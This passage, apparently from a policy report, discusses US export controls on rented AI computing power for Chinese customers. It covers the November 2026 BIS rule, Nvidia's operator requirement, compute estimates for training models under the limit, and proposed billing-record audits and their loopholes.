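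Sytsma argues that governments should use the time they gain to build defences and to control whatever else an actor needs to cause harm with an AI capability. For a biological weapon, that might be laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after computing power becomes cheap.

Raising the cost of access can also push users towards channels that authorities can't monitor. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between these channels and ones that authorities can monitor. In the model, higher costs can steer users towards the monitored channels, have little effect, or make uncontrolled spread worse. If the checks mainly inconvenienced honest data centres, for example, some customers might move to unmonitored gaming cards.

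### Rented computing power

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad, where they pass every location check. Epoch AI's 660,000 figure excludes rented computing power, so it understates how much restricted hardware Chinese companies can use.

BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. The November 2026 rule, with its limit of 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) for Chinese customers, reversed that. Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who the customers are. According to National Law Review, BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

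Nvidia requires operators to get 51% of their business from outside China. For large sites, this requirement is looser than the BIS rule. If Nvidia measured business by computing power, an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times what the BIS rule allows without a licence. For operators with fewer than about 1,500 H100s, Nvidia's limit would be stricter.

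A company that stays within the BIS limit can still train a large model. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s perform about 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a month. Training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large took an estimated 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a Chinese developer could train a similar model on rented chips in just under three months without the data centre needing a licence. Training a leading model of 2026 would take far more operations, so the developer would have to rent from several unconnected data centres or use chips elsewhere.

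Avellar and Grunewald propose using billing records and usage logs to audit how much computing each customer receives. Because a customer could split its work among several cloud providers, they suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. These audits need no new feature on the chip, but they require providers to disclose commercially sensitive records.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for its recommender system and use some of them to train a language model. An auditor couldn't detect this from the chips' location or the customer's name, and would have to examine what the chips were computing.

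The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed new authority to regulate rented computing. Congress hasn't passed the bill. If a court decided that BIS lacked the authority, Chinese companies could again rent chips abroad without this limit.
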